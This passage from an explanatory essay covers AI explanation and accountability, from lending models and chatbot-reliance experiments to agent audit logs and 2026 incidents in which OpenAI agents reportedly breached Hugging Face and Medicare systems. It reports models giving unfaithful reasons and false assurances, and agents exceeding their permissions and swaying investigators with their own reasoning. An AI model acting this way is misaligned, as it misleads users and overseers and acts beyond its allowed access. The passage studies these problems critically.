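The method also counted a factor as mentioned if the model wrote that it was irrelevant, as xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often did with applicants' backgrounds in loan decisions. It would therefore miss a model that wrote "ethnicity plays no role here" but let ethnicity affect the decision. For the applicant, this could be worse than not mentioning ethnicity at all, because she would have a false written assurance.

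The experiment has other limits. An AI model wrote the altered applications, and a sentence about religion may have changed more than the applicant's religion. The researchers discarded 42 per cent of the candidate details after a quality check, but some flawed pairs probably remained. The method also can't find an influence that nobody, human or AI, thinks to test. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the method detected 34 of the 40 biases planted this way.

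Even so, this is a much better check than reading the model's reasons, because it doesn't depend on them. A bank could run the check before using its model and again after every update. The applicant can't, since she has only one file and one decision. LIME and SHAP could show her which words seemed to matter, but they have the same weaknesses here as on any complex model.

The bank could also test the model's stated reasons. If the model writes that three debts caused the refusal, the bank can remove two of them and run the application again several times. If the model still refuses, its stated reason was at best incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues showing that language models are unreliable at naming the smallest change that would have altered their answer, so a bank should test any advice about what to change on the model before sending it to an applicant.

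### Letting a fixed rule decide

Testing can expose a false reason, but a bank could also set up the work so that the stated reason has to be the real one. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into code and a computer runs the code to get the answer. The code accurately shows how the computer got from the translated question to the answer, because the computer ran it.

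For loans, the bank could go further and write the rule itself. The language model would only read the form and letters and fill in the applicant's income, debts and years in her job. The scorecard would then decide. The arrangements differ in how much of the decision they make checkable:

| Arrangement | What anyone can check | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides and writes reasons | Whether the reasons sound sensible | Anything in the file may have influenced the decision |
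| The model writes a program for each application | How the program produced the decision | The model may write a stricter program for some applicants |
| The model extracts facts and the bank's fixed rule decides | How those facts produced the decision | The model may misread the facts |
| The same, with a quotation for each fact | Also where each fact came from | The model may overlook a relevant passage |

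The fixed rule is better for lending than a new program for each application, because it treats the same facts the same way for every applicant. It also helps US lenders meet their legal duty to give the reasons they actually used, because they can read those reasons from the calculation. A language model could still turn the reasons into a polite letter, as long as the bank checked that the letter matched them.

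Any bias would now have to enter through the extracted facts or the bank's own rule. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000, has two debts and writes that she has worked for her employer "since 2021, apart from a year caring for my father". If the model counts four years, she scores 20 + 40 − 10 + 8 = 58 and the bank refuses her. If it counts five, she scores 60 and gets the loan. A model that counted the year of care for some applicants but not others could discriminate without changing the rule.

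But this error is far easier to find than an unmentioned influence on a free decision. The applicant would learn from the letter that the bank had counted four years, and she could dispute that. The bank could have staff read 200 letters and compare their figures with the model's. It could also change only the names in the letters and see whether the model's figures changed. This would be Arcuschin's test, except that most fields would have a known right answer.

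The arrangement works less well for the information that makes a language model attractive, such as a letter explaining that the applicant missed two payments while she was in hospital. A scorecard has no field for this. The bank could add one, such as "Did illness cause the missed payments?", but answering it takes judgement, and the model's reason for answering "no" would be more generated text. The bank could send such letters to a loan officer, or let the model answer and test it with pairs of letters that differ only in the name. If the model answered "yes" to 40 per cent of the letters with one set of names and 30 per cent of the same letters with another, the bank would at least know to stop using the model for that field.

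## How do trust and accountability work when there is no single decision to explain?

A bank can use a fixed rule for loans because every application requires the same kind of decision, but chatbots and agents get all kinds of requests. Suppose the refused applicant asks an agent to combine her three debts into one cheaper loan. The agent reads her bank statements and emails, compares lenders' websites, sends her payslips to two of them, signs her up with one and pays off the old debts. This takes 600 small steps, and a month later she finds she is paying more than before.

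It is hard even to tell whether the agent did badly. The new loan might cost more each month but less overall, and whether that is better depends on how secure her job is. If she had asked a chatbot whether to pay off her credit card or build up savings, she could check the interest rate it gave her but not the advice as a whole. Counting how often people accept right and wrong advice works only for the parts of an answer that someone can check.

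The agent's inputs are also harder to check. The bank's scorecard used three inputs, and she could ask to see them. The agent used her request, her emails, every page it opened and the results of its own earlier steps, so the list grew as it worked. If one comparison site listed an out-of-date interest rate, she couldn't correct the error until she knew the agent had visited that site.

She would also struggle to say which step was the decision. Perhaps at step 40 the agent dropped every lender that asks for a phone call, and the cheapest one was among them. "This was the cheapest of the remaining offers" would then be a true explanation of the final choice, but she wouldn't learn about the mistake from it. Even a very reliable agent makes such mistakes if it takes enough steps. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one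 error in 600 is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

Finally, no one has taken responsibility for the outcome in the way a lender does by signing a refusal letter. The user set the goal, one company trained the model, another built the app, and a third published the wrong interest rate. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and it is worse here because the companies can also blame the user for giving the agent access to her accounts.

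### When a chatbot explains its answer

Researchers can restore one of the missing conditions by asking chatbots factual questions, which have right answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 308 US adults. The researchers registered its design and analysis in advance. Each person answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once.

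Real chatbots wrote the explanations and found the sources. Each explanation was a paragraph of supporting facts that did not necessarily describe how the chatbot reached its answer. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
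| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources.

The high figures for wrong answers are partly due to the questions. Kim and colleagues chose 12 questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Theta was also right only half the time, far less often than current chatbots, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

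The best display depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Adding an explanation to the sources led to 6.5 more correct decisions per 100 answers when the chatbot was right, and 8.7 fewer when it was wrong. If those rates held at other levels of accuracy, adding an explanation would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, people would get 74 answers out of 100 right with sources and an explanation, and 69 with sources only. They would still do worse than somebody who accepted every answer and got 90 right, as in the earlier experiments on narrow tasks.

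Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click, and 19.5 per cent for those who had no sources. Clicking seems to have helped, although people who click may be more careful anyway, and most of their answers were still wrong.

These sources were also all real and relevant, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Some participants wrote that merely seeing sources made an answer more credible. A bad source could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing to the majority who never open it.

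People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself: 69.7 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. In one case, Theta generated the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half.

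Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. If the effect is real, a company that trained its chatbot to stop contradicting itself, without making it more accurate, would remove one of the few signs of error that users can notice for themselves.

### Evidence on the same page

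Perhaps people would check more if they didn't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested an AI fact-checker that displayed its verdict, its certainty and two expandable boxes containing the documents it had used. The 208 participants judged eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. They could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. About a third got an explanation of the verdict, a third got an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, and the rest got neither.

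All but three participants opened at least one evidence document, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Participants used correct verdicts 73.4 per cent of the time and wrong ones 35.7 per cent. The difference is much larger than in Kim's experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable, because asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence in front of them. But with about 70 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Kim's table. People who got the ordinary explanation used wrong verdicts 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for those who got none.

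Explanations partly replaced checking. Without an explanation, 83 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim. With one, 55 or 57 per cent did, depending on the type of explanation. This does no harm if the explanation summarises the documents correctly, but someone who reads only the explanation can't tell whether it does.

People who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people, and they don't show what causes what. Distrust may lead people to check the evidence, as one participant described: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Or people may find mistakes when they use the evidence, and then lose trust. If distrust does lead people to check, a company that made its chatbot feel more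 trustworthy would discourage the checking that protects users from its errors.

The researchers had removed the publishers' names so that participants wouldn't judge the documents by reputation. Some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and found it more credible if it contained statistics. Evidence that is easy to open can still mislead people who have no way to judge its source.

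### Pointing to a clue, and keeping score

An explanation can also refer to something the user already has. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents in two quiz tournaments. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers with their explanations and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6 per cent, so here people and AI together did better than either alone.

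When an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one round, an agent was 95 per cent confident in a team's guess, while another disagreed with 80 per cent confidence. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it cited the wording of the question, and switching turned out to be right.

This fits the earlier argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer, since a player can immediately compare a cited clue with the question. But Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations at random, and agents may have cited clues more often on questions they found easy. Players also responded to superficial features such as quotations, which were a good predictor of whether they chose an explanation. Signs that the agent had understood the question were better predictors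 of whether the answer was right. A developer could therefore add quotations to every explanation without making the answers more accurate.

Explanations also had little influence overall. When teams revised an answer, the researchers attributed 4.4 per cent of the decisions to an explanation and 54.8 per cent to agreement between the agents.

Players learned a lot from watching the agents perform. Before each round, teams chose agents they knew only by nickname, and they picked them roughly in order of how well the agents played. When two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later.

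In another part of the game, which was closer to handing a task to an agent, the agent could answer without asking its human teammates, who could only leave it on or mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and got 79 per cent of the benefit that perfect timing would have brought. But 73 per cent of the mutings came later than they should have, sometimes after the agent had already lost points for the team.

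The teams could learn this quickly because a moderator marked every answer within seconds. The woman with the new loan saw the first sign of trouble only after a month, and she may never find out about the cheaper lender. She would therefore learn much less from experience, and what she learned about loans might not apply when she asked the agent to book a holiday.

### Records for a long chain of actions

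The agent could write her a summary, such as "I compared 12 lenders and chose the cheapest offer." Like any language model's explanation, the summary might not match what the agent did. Even an accurate summary of ten steps would leave out the other 590, and the agent would have chosen which ones to mention. Giving a reason for every step wouldn't solve this, because she would have to read 600 reasons, and each could be sensible even if the overall result wasn't.

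Her first questions are in any case about facts, which ordinary software can record while the agent works:

| Record | What she could find out |
|---|---|
| Actions, with times | Which sites the agent visited, what it sent and what it paid |
| Permissions | Whether she had allowed it to share payslips or sign a contract |
| Responsible people | Who gave it access, who could stop it and who must repair the damage |
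| The agent's own account | What it may have been trying to do at each step |

If she allowed the agent to compare offers but not to accept one, accepting the loan was a breach, however well the agent can justify it. Establishing this doesn't require knowing what went on inside the model. The app could also have blocked the signature, which would have been more useful to her than an explanation afterwards. If the app company must name an employee who approved the agent's access to payments, it can't later claim that the model acted on its own.

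The software that keeps these records should be separate from the agent, so that the agent can't change them. The agent's own account is still useful, because a note such as "Dropped lenders that require a phone call" would lead an investigator straight to step 40. But the investigator should then compare the note with what the agent did.

Investigations of AI agents can give too much weight to the agents' own reasoning. In summer 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined how agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They used AI models to help analyse the agents' activity. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous".

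Records also help only people who have access to them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to one week of an episode that lasted two months, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. The researchers could then test why an agent behaved as it did, instead of relying on the reasons the agent wrote down.

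### OpenAI before an Australian committee

A second incident led to a public hearing. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI says the agent did not access any personal health records.

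In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was the actor. It had developed the model and was running the agent itself, so there was, unusually, little doubt about who was responsible. The forum was a parliamentary committee on AI, whose 12 members questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on 6 October. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

Kwon gave an account and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". These exchanges were about what people at OpenAI knew, when they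 knew it and whom they told. Even a faithful explanation of the agent's actions could not have answered those questions.

The hearing included the debate that Kun finds missing from most work on accountable AI. OpenAI has also changed its behaviour. Kwon promised that the company would notify affected parties at once, even if it didn't yet understand what had happened. KBC reports that, the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours.

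But the committee depended on the company for most of its facts. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day using AI models to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had informed more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. The committee's twelve members couldn't repeat either search, so they had to take both companies' word for the results.

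The government, like the company, had questions to answer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed internal government delays and worries.

So far, the consequences mainly affect how future incidents will be handled. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Until now, companies could decide for themselves whether to tell anyone. The government intends to introduce the law in Parliament in 2027.

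HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report on an aggregator site, states that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If OpenAI does go unpunished, the process will have failed by Kun's standard, which requires a sanction, although the company did get plenty of bad publicity. But a company whose next breach attracts less attention may have little to fear until the law is in force.

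Medicare's patients were not involved. No agent had made a decision about them, so they had nothing to appeal or ask to have explained. Only a body that acts for the public could take up the matter.

### Published rules and conversation

People may have reasons to trust general assistants that they don't have for trusting a credit score. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which they can't do with a letter refusing them credit.

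Published rules could supply the explicit contract that Jacovi and Miller require. Suppose a company promises that its agent will never buy anything without the user's confirmation. Testers could set up 1,000 purchases and publish how often the agent broke the rule. If it broke the rule twice, people would have good grounds to trust it with their shopping, and if a later version broke it 50 times, they would have grounds to stop. Testing a rule such as "be helpful and honest" is much harder, because testers would first have to agree on what counts as breaking it.

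Without such tests, the rules describe only what the company intends. OpenAI has described the Medicare breach as an accident, so reading every rule the company publishes would not have helped an Australian predict it. The chatbot experiments described here also provide no evidence that reading such rules helps people rely on an assistant at the right times, because Kim, Warren and Gor gave their participants explanations, sources or evidence, but no company's rules.

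A little evidence comes from conversations with ChatGPT. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use it to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again, with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they kept their original answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, two of them after ChatGPT's answer had changed in the same way.

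Asking a chatbot follow-up questions can help people find its mistakes. In a study of 16 people using ChatGPT, one participant noticed that it had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. But overall, participants became more confident without becoming much more accurate. At least nine also believed that ChatGPT's responses described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, though they had no way to check this. The study was small and used a 2024 model, and people may get better at using follow-up questions with practice.

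Trust in an assistant is easier to justify for particular uses than for the assistant as a whole. A woman who often asks a chatbot about tax, and opens the official page it cites each time, can learn how reliable it is on that subject. That gives her some reason to trust its next tax answer, even if she checks less often, but hardly any reason to let the same model move money between her accounts.

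Published rules may be more useful to a forum than to a user. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its own voluntary actions. The committee could therefore criticise an 84-day delay but couldn't point to a deadline the company had missed. If the new law required companies to report a breach within, say, three days of discovering it, a regulator could compare the discovery date in the company's records with the date of the email.
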